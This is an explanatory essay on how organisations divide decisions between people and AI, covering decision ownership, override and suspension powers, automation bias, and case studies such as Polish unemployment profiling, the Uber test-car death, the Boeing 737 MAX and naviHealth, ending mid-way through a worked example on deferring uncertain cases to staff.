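# Dividing decisions between people and AI, and when people may override it

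## What it means to own a decision that AI assists

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use AI systems to help make decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or which patient needs a second scan. Usually the AI does part of the work and people do the rest, so someone in the organisation has to decide how to divide the work, when a person may reject the AI's output, and who is accountable if the decision turns out badly.

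A decision owner is a named person who has authority over a decision, or a class of decisions, and must answer for the outcome. The owner does not have to make each decision personally. A head of lending can own thousands of loan decisions a month without reading a single application, provided she controls how the bank makes them. The division of roles, which some writers call role segregation, is the explicit split of the steps in a decision between people and machines.

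### The steps of one decision

A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month. A scoring model bought from a software company estimates the chance that each applicant will fail to repay, and the bank lends when the estimate is below 10%. In a typical month, 7,000 applications meet this threshold. Software approves them and pays out the money while a supervisor watches a dashboard from which she can stop a payment. The other 3,000 go to five loan officers with a recommendation to refuse, and an officer must confirm each refusal before the bank sends it.

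| Step | What happens at the invented bank | Who or what holds the step |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and threshold | Choose the 10% line | Head of lending |
| Gather facts | Collect income, debts and repayment history | Software, with a clerk for missing papers |
| Predict | Estimate the chance of default | Scoring model |
| Recommend | Compare the estimate with the line | A rule in the bank's software |
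| Decide | Settle the application | Software for the 7,000 approvals, a loan officer for the other 3,000 |
| Act | Pay the money or send the refusal | Payment and letter systems |
| Review | Read a sample of finished cases for errors | Credit-quality team |
| Hear appeals | Reconsider a refusal when the applicant objects | An officer who did not handle the case |

The bank could replace the clerk with a document-reading program, or hand the refusals to software as well, and the other rows would stay the same. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating four of the steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They point out that a model that produces a credit score differs in law and in risk from an AI agent that refuses the application and writes the refusal to the file. An AI agent is a system that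 takes actions through software tools, often many in a row. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, builds the separation of steps into the software. One component estimates the probability of default, a later step compares it with a threshold and assigns a risk level, and a human reviewer makes the final lending decision.

The threshold reflects much of the bank's judgment, even though it looks like a technical setting. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) explains why, using the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment that might be fraudulent. A prediction gives the chance of fraud, but the bank also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by letting a fraud through. The paper calls working out these payoffs "judgment".

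The same arithmetic applies to loans. Suppose the invented bank earns €1,000 on a loan that the customer repays and loses €9,000 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the chance of default, lending breaks even when 1,000(1 − *p*) = 9,000*p*, which gives *p* = 10%. Now suppose the head of lending concludes that turning away a sound customer also costs the bank €1,000 in future business. Lending is then better as long as 1,000(1 − *p*) − 9,000*p* > −1,000(1 − *p*), which holds up to about 18%. If the model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 15%, the bank refuses the loan under the first rule but grants it under the second, even though the model's estimate is the same.

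Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb assume that only people can do this part. That assumption is now dated, because current AI systems can propose a sensible figure for the cost of losing a good customer. But a proposal doesn't settle whose figure the bank should use, which is a question of authority.

We can also use authority to identify who decided the 7,000 approvals that nobody read. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) says that in automated operations, an executive may have exercised authority earlier, by approving the objectives, thresholds and permissions. On that view, the head of lending decided those cases when she approved the 10% line, and she cannot answer a question about any of them by saying the computer did it.

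### Task, authority, accountability and liability

People often use "responsible" for four different things. Suppose a clerk at the invented bank enters an applicant's income as €25,000 instead of €52,000, so the model's estimate of the default risk is too high, and a loan officer confirms the refusal. The clerk had the task of entering the income, and the officer had authority over the case. The head of lending has to explain to the board why the process didn't catch the mistake. If the refusal broke the law, a court may order the bank to pay compensation.

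In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) distinguish between an actor, who performs an activity, and authority, which is permission to turn someone's contribution into a decision with consequences. They write about research teams that include AI, but the distinction applies elsewhere too. The two are often separate, as when a reviewer can point out a flaw but has no power to stop the work. Authority is also specific to particular actions, so someone who may approve a loan is not automatically allowed to change the approval threshold.

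Accountability, as the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the head of lending, the forum might be the board or a banking regulator. A scoring model can supply part of the explanation, but it can't face consequences such as losing a job or licence.

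Liability is narrower: it concerns who must pay or accept a penalty under the law, and it can fall on a company even when no single employee did anything blameworthy. These terms are easily confused. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, a commentary on the intergovernmental body's AI principles, cautions that accountability, responsibility and liability are different concepts and that the words change meaning between languages.

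Organisations create problems when they make people accountable for decisions without giving them authority over those decisions. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) says that before releasing AI-assisted work, the reviewer should honestly be able to say, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". This is a good test of seriousness, but a reviewer can be willing to take the blame and still have no means of catching a mistake. Zheng and colleagues say the person approving must also be able to inspect the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation or pass it upwards. Otherwise the approval is a formality, and the reviewer may take the blame for outcomes beyond her control.

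### Overrides, suspensions and appeals

An override is a person's decision to replace or reject the machine's output in a single case. For example, a loan officer at the invented bank sees that an applicant whom the model put at 14% has a signed contract for a better-paid job, which the model's data missed, and she approves that one loan.

Now suppose a faulty data feed has recorded zero income for every self-employed applicant. Officers could correct the files one at a time, but they would miss some, and the feed would introduce more errors the next day. The bank needs a suspension, which means stopping the AI system altogether until someone repairs the feed.

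The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, treats overriding a decision and halting the whole system as separate powers. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether an operator's task description explicitly mentions overriding. A separate item asks whether operators have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system when they suspect a systemic problem, without fear of reprisal. In the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has a design fault and should stay out of use until someone has dealt with the risk. Repeated overrides for the same reason, such as forty in a week, are therefore an argument for suspending the system.

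An appeal comes from outside the organisation, when a refused applicant asks for another look, usually after the refusal has taken effect. Appeals bring in facts that the bank never had, but they reach only the people who complain, and an applicant who does not know that software had a part in the refusal may see nothing to complain about. In some circumstances EU law gives people a right to human intervention in an automated decision, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*. That right belongs to the applicant, whereas the power to override belongs to the officer. The bank defines that power in its override rules, which are written guidance on who may override, when, for what reasons and with what record.

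### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve each of the machine's decisions before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the machine act and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch.

A quick way to tell them apart is to ask what happens when the person is absent. If all five loan officers at the invented bank fall ill, refusals pile up unsent, so the officers are in the loop. If the supervisor at the dashboard falls ill, the 7,000 approvals still go out, so she is on the loop. The bank uses one model in both arrangements, so "does the system have a human in the loop?" has no single answer. Baum and Laux make the same point with a self-driving car. The driver must confirm each lane change and can alter the route, but emergency braking happens too fast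 for anyone to correct. A person can only adjust the braking settings beforehand and revise them with experience, which Baum and Laux also count as a form of oversight. The head of lending does much the same when she revises the 10% line.

Writers disagree about which arrangement protects people better, partly because they use the terms differently. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), uses "on the loop" for review after the machine has acted, and generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. It gives the example of an insulin pump, where a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient takes it. Baum and Laux reply, in effect, that a person who clicks "approve" on everything protects nobody, and that a well-prepared supervisor who leaves most cases alone may do better. The insulin example is persuasive because an overdose is hard to reverse. The case for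 requiring approval is weaker where mistakes are easy to reverse, and approval may not be a real check when one person must give it hundreds of times a day. In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, Laux observes that AI agents, which act on their own recommendations, tend to move people from in the loop to on the loop.

Two organisations usually share the work of making either arrangement possible. The provider supplies the AI system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In the invented bank example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A company that builds a model for its own use is both. The provider can put an override button on the screen, but only the deployer can tell its staff that they may press it and give them time to think first.

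### How a recommendation becomes the decision

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among organisations' mistaken assumptions the belief that a supervised decision cannot be an automated one. The invented bank would be relying on this assumption if it said of its 3,000 refusals that the model only advises and people decide. Before the officer sees a recommendation, the system has already selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them, so she starts from a proposed answer. The EDPS reasons that if she accepts it mainly because a machine produced it, the process has become equivalent to an automated one, even if the decision is formally hers.

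Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. It also cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary in England deployed in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool.

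Frequent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If a model is usually right, a careful officer will usually agree with it. Suppose the loan officers at the invented bank confirm 2,940 of the 3,000 recommended refusals. They could reach that 98% by checking every file thoroughly and finding 60 errors, or by skimming the pile and stopping at the 60 strangest files. To tell which happened, the bank would have to find out what the officers do when the recommendation is wrong.

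People can rubber-stamp a model's recommendations, approving them without real review, even when they don't trust the model. Five officers with 3,000 files to review in 20 working days each have 30 files a day, or 16 minutes per file in an eight-hour day. A single officer would have 150 files a day and about three minutes for each, so she might confirm nearly everything the model recommends even if she thoroughly distrusts it. The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding a machine because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

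A system can also settle outcomes by controlling what people see. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI ranking determines which candidates go forward. The people who judge those candidates exercise real judgement, but they cannot reconsider anyone below the cut, because no human has looked at those applicants. Better training for the interviewers would not help the excluded candidates. At the invented bank, the approvals are hidden instead of the rejections. Its loan officers never see the 7,000 approvals, so they cannot catch a bad loan among them. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, a legal analysis of decisions made in several stages, adds that an organisation may automate the process for some people and not for others.

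The EDPS proposes that, where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should by default treat the system as if it were acting on its own, and oversee it accordingly. It does not class every recommendation system as an automated decision-maker. The EU's highest court has gone some way towards the EDPS's approach for credit scores, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA that Baum and Laux cite. Under the proposal, the invented bank would govern the 3,000 refusals as though the model had issued them, even with an officer's name on every letter. Any organisation that uses AI in its decisions still has to settle who owns which decision and when a person may depart from the AI's recommendation, because a name on a letter settles neither.

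## How unclear roles and missing override rules cause harm

The EDPS adopts a list by Sarah Sterz and colleagues of four things an overseer needs: enough information to overrule a machine, the authority to do so, a working means of intervening, and intentions that fit the job. In each of the four cases below, at least one of these conditions was missing or is alleged to have been. Two of the systems, a Polish points formula and Boeing's flight-control software, were conventional automation rather than AI, but the people supervising them faced much the same problem.

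### Poland: a right to override with almost no guidance

In May 2014, Polish job offices began sorting unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance". A counsellor interviewed each person and completed a 24-question form on a computer. Eight answers came from existing records, and the counsellor picked the other sixteen from fixed lists. The software converted the answers into points and proposed a profile. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help. About a third of the unemployed were placed in profile III, which excluded them from the regular programmes.

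Officially, people made this decision. The labour minister's regulation, *Rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego* (2014), required the job office to analyse each person's situation and chances, and the software allowed the counsellor to change the proposed profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. The two researchers later put the share of corrections below 4%, which is still low.

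Counsellors' working conditions suggest that the low override rate does not mean the formula was usually right. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. In 2015 most interviews took at most four minutes. Poland's state audit office found that jobseekers in most of the offices it inspected had trouble understanding some of the questions. Flaszyńska (2020) reports in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* that the auditors thought this could put people in the wrong profile.

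Agreeing with the computer was also easier, because counsellors who changed the proposed profile had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect. The system displayed a warning in green that it registered every change. According to *Poland*, an article by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, counsellors lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they, too, feared scrutiny from above.

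The EDPS also says that counsellors had no clear guidelines on when to override, which is nearly right. The ministry's handbook gave counsellors one reason to change a profile, a discrepancy they sensed between the jobseeker's attitude and answers. This is advice for catching people who game the interview, and it doesn't help a counsellor who believes every answer but still thinks the formula has misjudged the person.

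Homelessness, for example, was not among the 22 listed reasons why someone might struggle to find work. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes how counsellors coped. One chose "too much competition" when she suspected that employers were rejecting an applicant for having no address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. So two counsellors could send the same person to different profiles, and the ministry could not tell from the form that homelessness was involved. The study also found that even staff who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to overrule it openly, and that some worked around it instead. The 0.58% therefore counts only the open disagreements, and the ministry could learn nothing from the others.

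Jobseekers had no separate way to appeal against a profile. The minister argued that they could ask for a new one at any time, and that an appeal body would have to judge an unrecorded conversation. In June 2018 Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, accepted the lack of a separate appeal in its *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018). But it struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, and gave the state twelve months to replace it. The decision rested on the minister's powers and left open who should answer to a person whom the system had put in the wrong profile. Job offices also wanted change. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 offices, which Flaszyńska reports, 80.1% wanted the profiling rules changed. Poland abolished profiling in June 2019.

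### The Uber test car: one driver as the last safeguard

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, which made her a human on the loop.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US crash investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross the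 road outside a crosswalk. The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but waited another second because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent needless emergency stops. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and doing too little about automation complacency, the inattention that sets in when a machine nearly always works. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two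 people to one. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had some control, since she had a brake pedal and could have put the phone away, but she had no say over the arrangement that made her attention the only remaining safeguard. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. Hours of uneventful driving make that checking harder. Uber could have predicted that some driver would eventually look away, and it had cameras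 that could have shown which drivers already did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who did not know what they were overriding

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crashes involved the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that followed fixed rules.

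MCAS read a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too steep, it moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it in normal flight. A pilot could counter it with a switch on the control column, but if the bad reading persisted, MCAS waited a few seconds and pushed the nose down again.

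Formally, the pilots were in command and could override MCAS with two cut-out switches that disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the approval of the US aviation regulator, the FAA. Boeing reasoned that a malfunction would look like a known fault, a runaway stabiliser, and that pilots would recognise it and react within about four seconds. The US House transportation committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and judged the result catastrophic.

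The same Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault the night before it crashed. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit that night, the crew used the cut-out switches, and the plane reached Jakarta. The next morning's crew had no such help. They countered MCAS more than twenty times without identifying what was pushing the nose down, while also dealing with other warnings caused by the same bad sensor. These pilots were fighting automation that nobody had told them existed, so the EDPS's account of the crash as partly a case of overreliance on automation fits poorly.

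Knowing the cut-out procedure was not always enough to stop MCAS. Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the procedure after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew did use the switches. But the plane was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the electric power, and MCAS activated again. After this second crash, regulators suspended the whole fleet, whereas a pilot could override MCAS only on their own flight.

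In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive said that in some cases the crews had not completely followed the procedures. Indonesian investigators, however, listed nine contributing factors, including the design, missing documentation and a badly calibrated sensor, as well as the crew's handling of the emergency. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

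### naviHealth: the claim that targets cancelled the right to depart

The naviHealth case is still in dispute, and much of what follows is allegation. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages the care that older patients receive after they leave hospital. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with a large database of earlier ones and estimates how many days the patient will need in a facility such as a nursing home. Many of these patients have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer such as UnitedHealth provides the cover that the US government otherwise gives older people. Officially, naviHealth's care coordinators follow each case, and a physician must approve any refusal to keep paying.

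In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, a 1% margin is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to a coordinator's average instead, she could let one patient stay longer only by sending others home sooner. Either way, she would still be formally free to disagree with a prediction, but would risk discipline for doing so.

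Patients' families filed a proposed class action in Minnesota the same day. One plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care in the year before he died. The complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. That inference is weak because, by the complaint's own figure, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. A 90% reversal rate shows that many of the challenged refusals were wrong, but it doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate.

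UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says coverage depends on federal Medicare criteria and the plan's terms. In February 2025 a federal judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed and dismissed the others, mostly because federal Medicare law displaced them. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

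UnitedHealth's reply barely addresses the complaint about targets. A tool that is advisory in every written policy can still determine the outcome if managers grade staff on how closely they follow it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, is a better-documented example of targets undermining staff checks. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, internal targets rewarded the number issued, and many employees sent them without proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests.

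### Where the blame lands

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern she found in cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

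The political theorist Dennis Thompson named an older problem, the problem of many hands, in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard, even in principle, to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Blame spreads so thinly that nobody has to answer for the result, unlike in a moral crumple zone, where too much blame falls on one person.

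Elish's idea fits the criminal outcome of the Uber case well. Vasquez, the driver, was convicted, while the company that had removed her colleague and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking was never charged. The idea fits the NTSB's findings less well, since the investigators criticised Uber at length and Vasquez had more control in the final seconds than the term implies. In the Boeing case, people blamed the dead pilots early on, but the attempt failed once investigators established what the company had left out of the manual.

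In Poland the pattern was reversed, because accepting the computer's profile protected the counsellor from blame, while the jobseeker bore the harm. A counsellor who changed the profile put a personal decision on record, which the ministry could question. The case also shows Thompson's problem: ministry officials wrote the questions and the scoring, local managers set the pace, counsellors ticked the boxes, and each could blame someone else. In the naviHealth dispute, the plaintiffs have sued the companies and not the care coordinators, so the coordinators have not so far become a crumple zone. But if STAT's account is right, the coordinators, like the Polish counsellors, faced a penalty for departing from the prediction and none for following it.

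The usual answer to the problem of many hands is to name a decision owner. This can create a crumple zone if the organisation gives that title to someone who cannot change the system, the staffing or the targets.

### How responsible overseers feel

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how software that narrows an overseer's choices affects her sense of responsibility. They analysed answers from 274 people recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, a sound signalled that the participant had to take over, and ten seconds later six possible actions appeared on screen. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

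The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three, a simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions and left four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the correct action available. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

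People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else (H = 98.87, p < .001, where H measures how far the groups' answers differ). They also felt they had done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference. The AI could therefore remove most of the options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as they still had a real choice. The option to reject everything did not seem to count as a real choice, since participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions and it could not save the drone.

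Only the group with one action made more accurate decisions than the others, so restricting overseers to one action improved safety but also weakened their sense of responsibility. Faas and colleagues ask whether a law should require a human overseer at all in such a setting. Their evidence on how people judge the AI is less clear. The abstract reports no change between the groups, but the results include a significant difference (H = 11.35, p < .01) between the people with one action and those with six.

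The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. An officer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button may feel that the decision was never hers, but her employer or a court may still hold her responsible. The participants were also not trained operators, and no real drone crashed.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues the opposite, that people take more of the responsibility on themselves when their partner is an AI. In its experiment, participants imagined assessing loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. The paper's thesis is compatible with the drone result, because a person working with software has no colleague to share the blame and so feels more exposed, unless the software has left her nothing to decide.

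### When the system itself is the problem

Some of these harms might have happened under any division of roles, because the systems were bad. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to justify deploying a defective system, since organisations may then test less thoroughly and expect staff to notice faults that even trained people miss. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) goes further, arguing that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help agencies and vendors defend flawed algorithms while shifting responsibility to front-line staff.

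This objection is strongest for the 737 MAX. Before the FAA let the plane fly again in late 2020, Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, act only once per event and never push harder than a pilot could pull back. Better manuals might have saved the Lion Air flight, as the previous night's crew suggests, but letting one faulty sensor repeatedly push an airliner's nose down would still have been bad design.

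Much of the Polish case fits as well. Internal ministry documents from 2013 set a goal of placing about 60% of the unemployed in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and the ministry adjusted the scoring until the proportions were close to that. A formula built this way rations help and does not measure who needs it. Clear override rules would have helped some people placed in the wrong profile, but even a counsellor who followed them perfectly would still have been correcting the effects of a quota case by case.

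Uber's software was also bad, but that is much less of an excuse because the car was a test vehicle. Uber put a driver in it because the software was unfinished, and relied on supervision to keep the car safe. A second crew member, regular checks of the video or working automatic brakes could each have prevented the death, even if the software had been no better at recognising pedestrians.

For naviHealth, the answer depends on evidence the court has yet to weigh. If the predictions are reasonable averages and the targets stopped staff from departing from them, the fault is in how the company managed its staff, and dropping the targets would fix most of the problem. If the predictions are badly wrong for large groups of patients, coordinators would still start from misleading numbers even if they were completely free to disagree.

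## Deciding which decisions go to people and which to AI

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council that listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, generalising from examples and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, calculating and doing many things at once. An engineer could break a job into functions and use the list to assign each one to a person or a machine.

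Parts of the list are out of date. Software now often recognises patterns in images better than trained people do. A more basic weakness is that the list assigns each function entirely to people or entirely to machines, so it doesn't cover the loan refusals at the invented bank, where a model recommends a refusal and a loan officer confirms it.

### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, described ten levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a shortlist or a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the person afterward, every time at level 7, on request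 at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer acts without involving the person at all.

At the invented bank, refusals are at level 5, and approvals are at level 6 provided each payment waits long enough for the supervisor to stop it. But 7,000 approvals a month is about 350 per working day, or roughly one every 80 seconds, which makes the supervisor's veto weaker than level 6 suggests.

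A single number also does not show differences between the parts of a task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore set a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The invented bank has automated the first two almost completely for every applicant. For refusals, it automates the selection of a decision to a middle level and then automates the letter. To choose the levels, designers look mainly at how each one affects people, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills. They also consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes are.

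Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this way of thinking in their 2002 paper "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?". MABA-MABA is engineers' shorthand for "men are better at, machines are better at". They objected that designers treat automation as a simple substitution, when giving one piece of a job to a machine also changes the rest of the job. People have to set the machine up, watch it and work out what it is doing, and they adapt their habits to it.

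Parasuraman and colleagues had already written that automation changes human activity rather than simply replacing it, so the two sides are closer than the title of the 2002 paper implies. They disagree about whether a scale of levels of automation can predict those changes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague David Kaber that the existing models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave.

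A more recent method starts from the work that will be left for people. Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* with an invented heating and ventilation company that wants AI to help prepare quotations. If the AI analyses the building data and writes the requirements, the engineers may no longer know enough about the building to tell whether the requirements are right. They also lose knowledge they need for their next task, planning the system. The paper's solution is to leave the analysis to the engineers and use AI during planning, where an engineer proposes a system and the AI lists points for and against it.

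Zinsli and colleagues want designers to settle the human role before they design any screens, because a good interface can't make an impossible role workable. This is sensible, but the paper illustrates the method with a fictitious company and doesn't test whether the method leads to better decisions. It also raises the question of whether officers at the invented bank can perform their role. They see only applications that the model recommends refusing, so after a few years they may have a poor sense of what an ordinary sound application looks like.

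### Criteria that conflict

An organisation dividing decisions between people and AI usually has to consider whether people or AI are more accurate on that kind of case, how much harm a mistake does, whether anyone can undo it, how many cases there are, how quickly each needs an answer, and whether the law requires a particular person to use their own discretion. For some decisions, all of these factors favour the same choice. Spam filtering, for example, suits AI because the volume is huge and a message in the wrong folder is easy to recover.

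Loan decisions are harder to divide. The invented bank has its officers check refusals, although reversibility alone would favor checking approvals, because money paid out is difficult to get back while a refused applicant can appeal or apply again. But there are more than twice as many approvals as refusals, and a wrong refusal mostly hurts the applicant, who had no say in how the bank arranged its checks. The bank's choice makes sense if it gives applicants' interests a lot of weight, but it would probably choose differently if it cared only about its own losses.

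If a model makes fewer mistakes than people on the most serious decisions, giving those decisions to a person, as many people feel is right, adds errors where they do the most harm. A person may still catch rare, disastrous mistakes even when the AI is better on average. This is plausible when the mistake looks odd, such as a €5 million loan to a student, but much less so when it is a believable figure in the wrong field.

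Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can react, however high the stakes are, such as a self-driving car's emergency braking. But if a statute requires a judge or official to exercise personal discretion, an organisation cannot automate the decision just because a model is more accurate, although software may still be able to gather the facts.

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) turns some of these criteria into a grid of risk and complexity. AI works alone on simple, low-risk tasks. A person leads on complex, high-risk tasks, and the AI criticises their reasoning. Preferences matter too. For example, a parent may want to read a bedtime story even if a machine could do it well.

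The grid is useful for a first sorting, but Afroogh and colleagues go too far in concluding that leaving AI out of a task altogether is never justified. They cite a 2023 analysis of medical care by Dai and Singh in which doctors do better without AI for some patients at intermediate risk, where uncertainty is greatest. In the same analysis, AI works best as a first screen for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones. An organisation cannot tell from a label such as "intermediate risk" whether its staff or its model will do better on a group of cases, so it has to measure both.

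### Passing uncertain cases to a person

Computer scientists have a formal version of this comparison, which they call triage or learning to defer. Let *L*ₘ(*x*) be the expected loss if the machine decides case *x*, *L*ₕ(*x*) the expected loss if a person decides it, and *c* the cost of the person's time. The machine passes the case to a person when

*L*ₕ(*x*) + *c* < *L*ₘ(*x*).

The expected loss is the chance of each kind of mistake multiplied by the harm it does, added up across all kinds. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) sets this out for hiring, where rejecting a good applicant and hiring a bad one do different amounts of harm.

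Suppose the invented bank's model, acting alone, would make the wrong decision on 800 of the 10,000 monthly applications, meaning one that a full review of the file would reverse. The model's decisions are least certain for the 1,000 applicants whose estimated risk is closest to the 10% line, and 300 of its errors are among them. The bank considers giving those 1,000 files to its officers, who would decide them without seeing the model's estimate.

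| Who decides the 1,000 uncertain cases | Errors among them | Errors in the other 9,000 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Staff with a 15% error rate | 150 | 500 | 650 |
| Staff with a 35% error rate | 350 | 500 | 850 |

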